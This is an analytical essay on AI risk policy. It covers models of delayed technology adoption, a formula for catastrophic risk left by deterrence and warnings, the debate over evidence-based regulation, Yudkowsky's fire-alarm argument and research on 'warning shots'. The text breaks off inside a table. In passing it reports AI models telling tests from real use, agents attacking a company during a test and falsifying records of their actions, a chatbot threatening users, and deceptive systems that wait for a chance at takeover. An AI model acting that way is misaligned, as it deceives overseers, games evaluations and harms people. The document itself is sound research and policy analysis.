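In the model's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors using the technology get stuck with it, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The probability that the technology is dangerous, *μ*, falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster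 improvement justifies a longer delay in this model because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay gives up little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

These figures rest on the pessimistic assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so the planner gives up very little by waiting. If it started out 50% better, the same formula would bring full adoption after about 29 years instead of 43 in the slower-growth case. Actual adoption has not followed the planner's path in either case. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more by early 2026. This fits Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. They suggest taxing use, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a set time.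 In theory, a tax levied after the disaster would have much the same effect, but they doubt that firms would expect it to be levied, since by then it would no longer change what anyone did.

Gans instead assumes, in a two-period model, that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns anything without adoption. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt if the chance of harm is below one in three. With learning, the best level of adoption in the first period changes as follows:

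| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible adoption | Learning by use, irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 36% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At 45%, a planner who can reverse course should adopt AI everywhere, even though they expect to lose 0.35 in the first period, because finding out that AI is safe would be worth more than that afterwards. If adoption is irreversible, the same planner should not adopt AI at all. The chance to learn makes a mild pessimist more willing to adopt AI when the decision can be reversed, and irreversibility makes even an optimist more cautious.

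Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", and it restores the case for delay when adoption is irreversible. The disagreement predates AI, as Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Gans thinks lab learning works for drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in tests. It works less well when people adapt to the technology. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and change people's behaviour only after millions use it.

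Bengio and colleagues report that AI models more often distinguish tests from real use, which also makes laboratory evidence less reliable, because a dangerous capability could escape detection before release. That weakens Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, but it doesn't make learning by use safe. Gans's argument for faster adoption concerns harms that he says have precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. He treats the catastrophic risks of artificial general intelligence separately. Learning by use is valuable in his model because the planner can still keep the rest of the economy from adopting AI. If the first clear sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, the planner learns of the danger too late to do this.

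Both models also make damage proportional to adoption. A catastrophe might instead come from a single system, perhaps one its developer never released, in which case slower adoption by hospitals and banks would do little to prevent it. The same problem limits small-scale testing, a compromise that several authors favour. In a commentary for Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development. Tran describes regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a system under a regulator's supervision, as a way to find risks that audits miss. A small experiment limits damage only if the damage is proportional to the size of the experiment, which is a fair assumption for a biased hiring tool but not for a system that can copy itself to other computers.

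### How much risk deterrence and warnings leave

Learning protects anyone only if the information arrives in time and changes what people do. A short formula combines this condition with deterrence. Take 100 possible paths of AI development that would end in irreversible catastrophe if there were no reactive tools. Let *d* be the share that deterrence removes because developers take more care. On the paths that remain, *w* is the chance that a warning comes first, *n* is the chance that someone notices and reports it in time, and *a* is the chance that people with the power to act do so in time and prevent the catastrophe. A warning averts a catastrophe only if all three happen, so the share of catastrophic paths that remain is

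(1 − *d*) × (1 − *w* × *n* × *a*).

With *d* = 0.3, *w* = 0.6, *n* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.5, deterrence removes 30 of the 100 paths. Of the other 70 paths, 42 produce a warning, someone reports about 29 of the warnings in time, and action averts about 15 catastrophes. About 55 paths still end in catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the four terms, and 0.3 is a high value for deterrence when no developer could pay for the harm. The table gives the share of paths that still end in catastrophe when one term improves and the others stay the same.

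| Term improved | Raised by 0.2 | Raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *d*, deterrence | 40% | 0% |
| *w*, a warning comes first | 50% | 46% |
| *n*, someone notices and reports it | 51% | 49% |
| *a*, people act on it | 49% | 41% |

Improving deterrence by one point helps most because deterrence works on every path and needs no further step to succeed. Of the other three terms, improving action helps most because it is the lowest. Even perfect reporting and action would leave 28%, because four in ten of the remaining paths give no warning. To get down to 10% without better deterrence, *w*, *n* and *a* would each have to be about 0.95.

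The formula can also help weigh liability against disclosure, which conflict because developers who fear lawsuits have a reason to report less. Suppose tougher liability raises *d* from 0.3 to 0.4. Overall risk then falls unless *n* drops from 0.7 to below about 0.26. A large loss of reporting would be tolerable if liability deterred developers that much more, but if *d* hardly rises, as the economics of very large harms suggests, even a small loss of reporting increases the risk.

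Deterrence through liability may also remove the paths that would have given warning, because careless developers probably have more small accidents. In the extreme case, all 30 removed paths would have produced a warning. Then only 30 of the remaining 70 would, *w* falls to 0.43, and about 60 catastrophic paths remain instead of 55.

Reactive tools are useless against catastrophe only if *d* is zero and at least one of *w*, *n* and *a* is zero. Bostrom's objection comes close to this case for a catastrophe without precedent. On less extreme assumptions, the tools remove a substantial share of the risk but leave a substantial share in place, and whether to add preventive rules depends on the drawbacks of those rules.

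### The cost of a false alarm

Anyone who acts before there is conclusive evidence will sometimes act against a danger that does not exist. Suppose reactive tools leave 55% of the original risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, and a preventive rule costing $50 billion would halve the remaining risk. The rule is worth its cost if the original chance of catastrophe is above about 1.8%. At 2% it is worth adopting, although in 98 cases out of 100 no catastrophe would have happened anyway, and critics would call the rule a false alarm.

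Good warnings make it more reasonable to wait. With perfect reporting and action, the reactive tools would leave 28% of the risk, and the rule would pay for itself only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 3.6%. But $10 trillion far understates the harm of human extinction, and the break-even chance falls in proportion as the harm grows.

The downside of a rule is easy to underestimate because much of it consists of inventions that are never made. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended. He presents this as a warning about regulation, but liability is a reactive tool. The study is evidence that liability can change behaviour before any harm occurs, but also that it can discourage useful work, so reactive rules can produce false alarms too.

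A mistaken rule does less harm if it is temporary. Sastry and colleagues recommend using controls on computing power only for risks that justify acting in advance, and periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the ideal tax on use eventually falls to zero if no disaster comes, provided that society learns about the danger faster than the technology grows. Real legislatures are less good at removing rules that are no longer justified. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench interventions that don't work.

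### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about new risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Acting early may mean adopting useless or harmful rules, and waiting may leave society exposed. The earlier edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), went further and warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jumped suddenly. According to the 2026 edition, AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to pass.

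One response is to collect evidence before passing demanding laws. Several members of Congress took this position in 2024 when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models, saying there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That year, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. They proposed studying AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues later added in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Science, 2025) that evidence does not automatically shape policy.

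This position applies its high standard only to policies that are hard to reverse, so it is more moderate than its opponents sometimes suggest. It extends Arrow and Fisher's logic to laws. Applying the same standard to every law while development continues is a problem. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of those calling for evidence-based policy were already sceptical of catastrophic risk, and that the implied advice was not to act on such risks until more was known.

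In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are familiar, easy to measure and convenient to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Industry also funds and carries out much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare present calls for more evidence with a doctor's testimony to Congress in 1965 against acting on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

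The comparison with tobacco shows that interested parties can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that demanding evidence is wrong in the case of AI. The example of the Challenger space shuttle is more useful. It flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped engineers to discount safety warnings. If every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. A clean safety record is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous technology would have caused visible trouble by now. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI when it asks policymakers to treat its findings as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling".

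Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue the opposite for process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 goals for process regulation include registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and monitoring after release. The last two are among the three main reactive tools, and would also help gather evidence. In February 2025, the European Union was the only one of the seven jurisdictions they compared that had enacted either tool.

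Casper and colleagues also point out that lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, since a plaintiff can use an engineer's worried email in court. A duty to document risks removes this advantage of staying silent. One objection is that such documents would lead to stricter rules and more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happened, it would be because the information had persuaded people, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

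Researchers now widely support these rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from the leading developers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) gives some reason to think that regulators can get evidence from outside the industry. It found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more citations of research and law in public comments on US federal AI policy. But outsiders can cite only what someone has published, so their comments do not replace reports from inside the companies.

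Process rules are less burdensome than bans, so a false alarm does less harm. But they mainly raise *n*, the chance that someone notices a warning and reports it in time. In the worked example, perfect reporting would still leave 49% of the catastrophic paths, partly because half of the reported warnings lead to no effective action. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best evidence they have, state how uncertain it is, and revise their controls as they learn. That approach depends on officials responding when the evidence changes. The 2025 edition of the safety report described systems that leave officials less discretion, because new evidence of a risk triggers a specific measure agreed in advance.

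## The no-fire-alarm argument and the experiments behind it

Officials can respond to new evidence of danger only if they agree on what it means. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that this agreement will not come in time for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He wrote for people who planned to start working on safety once AGI looked closer, but the argument applies equally to legislators waiting for a clear sign.

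### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky begins by observing that a fire alarm is weak evidence of fire. He could not remember one that had signaled a real fire, and smoke coming from under a door is a much better sign. Yet people who hesitate when they see smoke will walk out when they hear an alarm. He concludes that they hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt that there is a fire. An alarm removes the fear by creating what game theorists call common knowledge. Everyone hears it, knows that the others hear it, and knows that leaving is now acceptable.

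Yudkowsky expects many signs of AGI before it arrives but no alarm, partly because even experts cannot tell how close a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Almost everyone else knew less than Wright and Fermi and was even more surprised. Yudkowsky argues that hearing "fifty years" tells a listener very little, because people also said it when flight really was decades away.

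He thinks AI researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. That feeling hardly changes as tools improve, because companies pay researchers to do whatever is difficult with the current ones. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

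At one conference, most of a panel of leading AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The best Winograd score was then 50–60%, and a new method soon reached about 70%. The Winograd prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but he thought the silence was more revealing, because people who were confident about the coming decades had struggled to make a confident prediction about the next two years.

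He also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this happening within 121 years. Those who were asked about every task instead gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The first group had just given dates for several particular occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later. Even so, a forecast that moves by 77 years because of how the question is asked is no basis for deciding when to start work.

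No single achievement would settle whether AGI is near either. The first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so each success partly shows that the task was easier than they thought. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a computer can play superb chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky found AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go more worrying because its methods were more general, but he admitted that anyone could argue otherwise. Leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI struck them as intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky thought that by then AGI would practically have arrived.

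Anyone who waits for an alarm will therefore wait too long. Yudkowsky does not expect a late scare to help, because institutions that ignore a foreseeable danger are usually failing in several ways at once, and one more sign would not fix them all. Postponement also becomes a habit. Supporters of his institute who planned to donate "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later.

The argument claims that no sign will produce agreement before AGI arrives, and that people will not act without agreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, largely accepted the first claim in a 2022 post. He thought a strong consensus about catastrophic risk was unlikely until AI systems already posed a meaningful existential risk each year. Yudkowsky relied on a psychological experiment to support the second claim.

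### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and others sat with two people the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke. The experimenters stopped after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which a student reported the smoke |
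|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |
| One student with two passive confederates | 10 | 10% |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to act as a student alone, about 98% of the groups would have reported the smoke. The actual rate is what one would expect if each student's chance of acting had fallen from 75% to about 15%. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 75%, which is still far below 98%.

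The psychologist Dominic Abrams later reran the experiment on film. He told Grace (2021) that he had used real participants, including some groups of three, and that people were always slower when they were not alone, though he never wrote up the results.

When asked what they had been thinking, the students who had stayed told Latané and Darley that they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two had decided it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little or no attention to the others in the room. This does not fit Yudkowsky's explanation very well, since he thinks people suspect a fire and are ashamed to show it. Latané and Darley thought instead that each student saw the others looking calm and concluded that the smoke was harmless. If they are right, people in this situation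 need better evidence of danger, rather than the permission to act that would help if they were embarrassed.

Embarrassment explains another of their experiments even less well. Darley and Latané put 72 New York University students in separate rooms for a group discussion over an intercom, during which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. According to a textbook from Macmillan, 85% of the students who thought they were the only listener went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students could not see or hear how anyone else was reacting, so they had no calm reactions to copy and nobody watching them. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the psychologists' explanation, "diffusion of responsibility", meaning that each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else might. The same problem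 could arise with danger signs from AI, since thousands of people see the same published test results.

Later research confirmed the effect but suggested that it was less paralyzing than it had seemed. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that people help less when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of passive confederates. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues published a study of security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

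One bystander is often enough to help the victim of an assault, and one employee who speaks up can be enough to get a dangerous AI incident reported. Stopping a dangerous project usually takes the agreement of many people, or of the few with authority over it, so the street footage gives more reason for optimism about reporting incidents than about stopping projects.

### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace accepts that people respond more slowly to danger when they are with others, but doubts that they need an alarm. Real alarms often fail to move people. In Abrams's film, participants sitting with actors stayed where they were while an alarm rang. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that when people do leave a building because of an alarm,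 they are often responding to authority, as when students leave a dormitory to avoid trouble with the university. She thinks a large part of the value of alarms is that they alert people who are asleep or too far away to smell smoke.

She expects concern to grow in small steps. In a possible fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Each person who risks seeming silly makes it easier for the next. A few worried scientists were investigating chemicals that damage the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the evidence in 1976, after which several countries banned some uses of the chemicals. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering after a few of them became concerned about certain experiments, although other scientists opposed this concerned group until the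 end.

These cases are good evidence against Yudkowsky's second claim, because people acted on disputed signs without any moment of general agreement, but they are weaker evidence that people act fast enough. Ozone loss was gradual and the layer could recover, so a response that took years still worked. Grace is more worried about AI than most people, and she suspects that the coordinated response will come too late.

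She also questions whether the fear of seeming afraid is the main cause of inaction. Leaving a smoky room alone feels to her much like wearing a cape in public or being the first to dance, and neither of those suggests cowardice. People may dislike standing out, or they may worry that leaving will look like trying to lead when nobody follows. If so, social pressure can sometimes encourage caution. Once worried people have formed a group, its members may find it awkward to seem relaxed, as happened with climate change and COVID-19.

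Grace asks whether the groups in the smoke experiment were wrong, since people on their own might be too jumpy. That may be true of some risks, but it is a poor defence of these groups, because telling the experimenter about the smoke would have taken a minute and ignoring a real fire could have killed them.

### Milestones that passed without agreement

Events since 2017 have tested Yudkowsky's first claim. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. This would be an alarm if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow, but there was never such agreement. A Google DeepMind system came within one point of gold in 2024, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in 2025. In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported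 that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores.

Informed people still disagreed about what to do after the gold medals. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan remained wary of restrictions based on anticipated harm. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to AISafety.info, AI has achieved earlier candidates for a fire alarm, including chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving, and most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

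The release of ChatGPT in 2022 came closer to being a fire alarm. It made the public much more aware of AI, and attention to AI safety then grew considerably. ChatGPT also seemed intelligent in conversation, one of the criteria Yudkowsky had expected AI to meet only when AGI had practically arrived. Many people who had talked to it still did not think AGI was close.

A milestone can also fail as an alarm because it doesn't show that AGI is near. Contest problems have definite answers that a program can practise on, so someone could accept a perfect score and still reasonably doubt that the same system could run a company. Continued disagreement is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's first claim, but it doesn't prove that people ignored an obvious danger.

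He also predicted that people would stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end, but that prediction has done less well. Opinions have shifted since 2017 without any single decisive event, as Ramakrishnan's did about dangerous capabilities between 2024 and 2026. This is closer to the gradual change Grace described, though gradual change can still come too late.

### Warning shots and lucky escapes

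Liability and incident reporting depend more on warning shots than on fire alarms, because they respond to harm and malfunction rather than to impressive test scores. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense shows that AI has become very capable, even without damage or misbehaviour, while a warning shot shows that AI is dangerous. An AI that wins a mathematics medal might be a fire alarm, whereas one that tries to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* explains that some people use the term only for disasters such as mass death, while others include any AI-caused event that inspires concern, even if somebody stops it before it does harm.

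Evidence of danger may persuade people whom evidence of capability does not. But many early warnings will be near misses, and people often learn the wrong lesson from those. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager whose project failed were significantly different. Experienced NASA staff showed this bias too.

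In a second set of experiments, participants had to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one of them, Dillon and Tinsley had students manage the daily operations of a vehicle and gave them estimates of possible wheel damage and payoffs for the results. All the students saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often, because the danger felt smaller to them.

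Feeling somewhat safer after an escape can be rational. Suppose a homeowner thinks her house is equally likely to be exposed, with a 40% chance of flooding in a severe storm, or sheltered, with a 5% chance. If a severe storm passes and she knows only that the house did not flood, she should lower the probability that it is exposed from 50% to about 39%. But if she also learns that the water stopped at the doorstep, which happens in 20% of severe storms at exposed houses and 2% at sheltered ones, that probability rises to about 91%.

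Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a rational update of this kind did not fully explain their results. Participants felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger afterwards and took more risk, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hazards as different as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. This is a reason for investigators of AI incidents to record how bad an incident could have been as well as how bad it was, as Gomez and colleagues did when they rated the exposed database of the platform for AI agents.

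AI incidents are often easy to explain away. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the reaction to early cases of AI systems deceiving people or trying to escape as "a collective shrug". Like the students who decided that the smoke was steam, people had harmless explanations available. The attempts were rare, they happened in contrived tests, and the AI might have been playing a role. Some of these explanations may have been correct, which is why such cases rarely settle an argument.

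A real disaster might not settle it either, because people could blame something other than the danger of more powerful AI. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a biological weapon, the AI's developer could argue for building a more intelligent model that would see through such tricks. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID-19. Scientists still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but even that possibility did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. By 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research, though there was little international coordination. COVID-19 shows that a huge shock can fail to produce an obvious precaution, but its disputed origin made it a less clear warning than an AI disaster with a known cause might be.

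### From rooms to companies and governments

The students in the smoke experiment were strangers with a few minutes to decide and no particular responsibility for the building. AI companies employ safety staff, and governments have agencies that investigate dangers, usually over months, so the experiment may make institutions look worse than they are. But the students had little to gain by staying in the room, whereas a company that keeps building AI can earn billions of dollars. The experiments can show that lucky outcomes and other people's calm distort judgment, but the 38% and 10% figures are no basis for estimating how often a company or government would ignore a warning.

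Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, analysed anomalies from two decades of NASA's unmanned flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when the agency emphasised safety over other goals, and when it stressed the project's significance. One agency's records cannot prove that the change in emphasis caused the change in reporting, but they suggest that the weakness Dillon and Tinsley found in individuals also appears in organisations, and that managers can reduce it.

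Several of Grace's remedies are for managers and officials. A dean can require students to leave when the alarm rings without looking frightened, because the rule is written long before any fire. An AI company could similarly give one person the authority to halt projects, as a fire warden can order people out of a building. Grace also suggests that people who think alarms are important should build one. They would choose measurable signs of danger in advance, decide which precautions should follow, and get the agreement of an authority that others will obey. These pre-committed thresholds would partly answer Yudkowsky's argument, because people would not have to agree on what a sign means after it appears. They would still have to agree beforehand, and someone would have to enforce the rule against companies that had changed their minds.

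Enforcement matters because a company that stops building dangerous AI is still in danger if its rivals continue, and it loses business to them as well, whereas a student who leaves the smoke-filled room is safe whatever the others do. An alarm that every company trusted could be enough if each would stop as long as the others did. But if each would rather continue while its rivals stopped, they could all agree that the danger was real and still carry on.

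## What researchers expect from AI warning shots

Governments could break this deadlock by making every company stop at once, but many people expect them to do so only after AI has caused a limited disaster. Waiting for a limited disaster can work only if it comes before an irreversible one and changes policy. In the formula for the risk that reactive tools leave, *w* is the chance that a warning comes first and *a* is the chance that people act on it in time.

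### Whether a smaller disaster will come first

People who expect early warnings point out that AI has improved gradually and that companies run many systems. They think weaker systems with similar flaws will probably try something harmful and fail before any system can take over a country. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system that programs better than any person might still misjudge how closely people are watching it. And if its developer would remove a system's aims in the next round of training, the system has a reason to act early, even clumsily.

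One argument against expecting warning shots relies on deceptive alignment, in which a capable system might behave well until it can succeed at a takeover. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that very few systems would be strong enough to frighten people yet too weak to take over. A system in that range would probably know it and wait. He gave about a 5% chance to a failed takeover attempt by a system that had little to gain from waiting. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expected no warning shot by default if systems were deceptive.

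A warning can also come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes extinction from an earlier point of no return, which people might pass without noticing. It mentions a researcher who would become more worried if an AI took control of a data centre, when it would probably be too late to act. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* adds that damage need not grow in proportion to ability, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

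The argument that AI systems would bide their time applies only to systems that want power and can plan for it, not to a system that cheats on its task or a criminal with an AI model. Some limited disasters are therefore likely to come before an irreversible catastrophe. But they may reveal little about a system that is hiding its aims, so people would have to generalise from one kind of failure to another.

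### Two forecasts from 2020

Kokotajlo counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half the people in government and AI research who doubted that AI threatened human survival. One commenter on the forum page for his question objected that even COVID-19 would probably not pass this test for pandemics. The commenter predicted plenty of warnings by a more ordinary standard. AI systems would fail on a large scale in ways that looked malicious, and then cover it up. Assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI employees would embezzle money. Developers would gradually eliminate these failures until only patient, treacherous ones were left. Whether the earlier failures had served as a warning would depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them.

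This forecast has held up fairly well. Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and some experimented with falsifying records of their actions. Those agents were capable enough to break into another company's systems, and they acted without waiting for a better opportunity. But they were trying to cheat on the test, not to seize power, so Kokotajlo's prediction about failed takeovers is still untested. Soon after making the forecast, he agreed that a series of minor events was more likely to persuade most sceptics than a single shock.

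### What surveys say about the odds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

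The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The experts therefore consider a limited disaster much more likely than a global one, but these figures do not give a value for *w*. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, 62 contain an event that meets the lower threshold and 5 of those contain a global catastrophe. The survey answers would be the same whether all five catastrophes follow a smaller disaster or none do.

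*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by MIT researchers, seems much gloomier. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. If business continues as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. But the harms they rated most severe included some from competition between developers, concentration of power and false information, which can build up without a single event that people would recognise as a warning. Cybercrime could similarly cause enormous harm through many separate frauds. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects the losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly.

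The most detailed estimates of whether a disaster would change policy come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In 2023, they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of discussion. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and how that estimate would change if certain events happened by 2030.

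One event was a single disaster in which AI would cause more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. Another was a pair of escalating disasters. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, would kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. Participants considered the escalating pair twice, once for about ten minutes and once for about an hour. The table gives each group's median answers. The figures in brackets are the risk if the event does not happen.

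| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: worried group | Chance of event: sceptics | Existential risk if it happens: worried group | Existential risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single disaster | 17% | 3% | 32% (22%) | 0.25% (0.10%) |
| Escalating pair, ten minutes' thought | 9% | 0.2% | 37% (23%) | 0.32% (0.10%) |
| Escalating pair, an hour's thought | 5% | 0.25% | 17% (23%) | 1.3% (0.10%) |

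A disaster would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it may also provoke a useful response. In the ten-minute forecasts, both groups expected disasters to raise the risk overall. After an hour's thought, the worried group expected escalating disasters to lower the risk by about a quarter, apparently because they thought society would react. The sceptics' estimate rose thirteenfold. They had assumed that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of trouble, and a second, larger disaster would suggest that both assumptions were wrong.

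With only 11 people in each group, the worried group's reversal could be chance. *Conditional Trees*, another Forecasting Research Institute project, also suggests that the response matters a lot. Of the questions it lists, the most informative about AI risk was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Participants expected the answer to give them about 6% as much information as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

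Policy may also change without a disaster. Six of the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said they had done so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously once GPT-4 was out. In the 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Respondents who expected this early cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and new powers under the EU AI Act. Those who expected it later thought voluntary restraint by companies would reduce the need for government action.

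### Eight conditions for a warning that works

A framework posted online in August 2026 breaks the question of policy change into eight conditions. Its authors want an immediate halt to developing more capable general AI, and they think it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. The table follows the framework's reasoning in applying the conditions to an AI-aided pandemic and to an AI-aided attack on infrastructure such as power or water supplies.

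| Condition | What it requires | Pandemic | Infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Yes | Yes |
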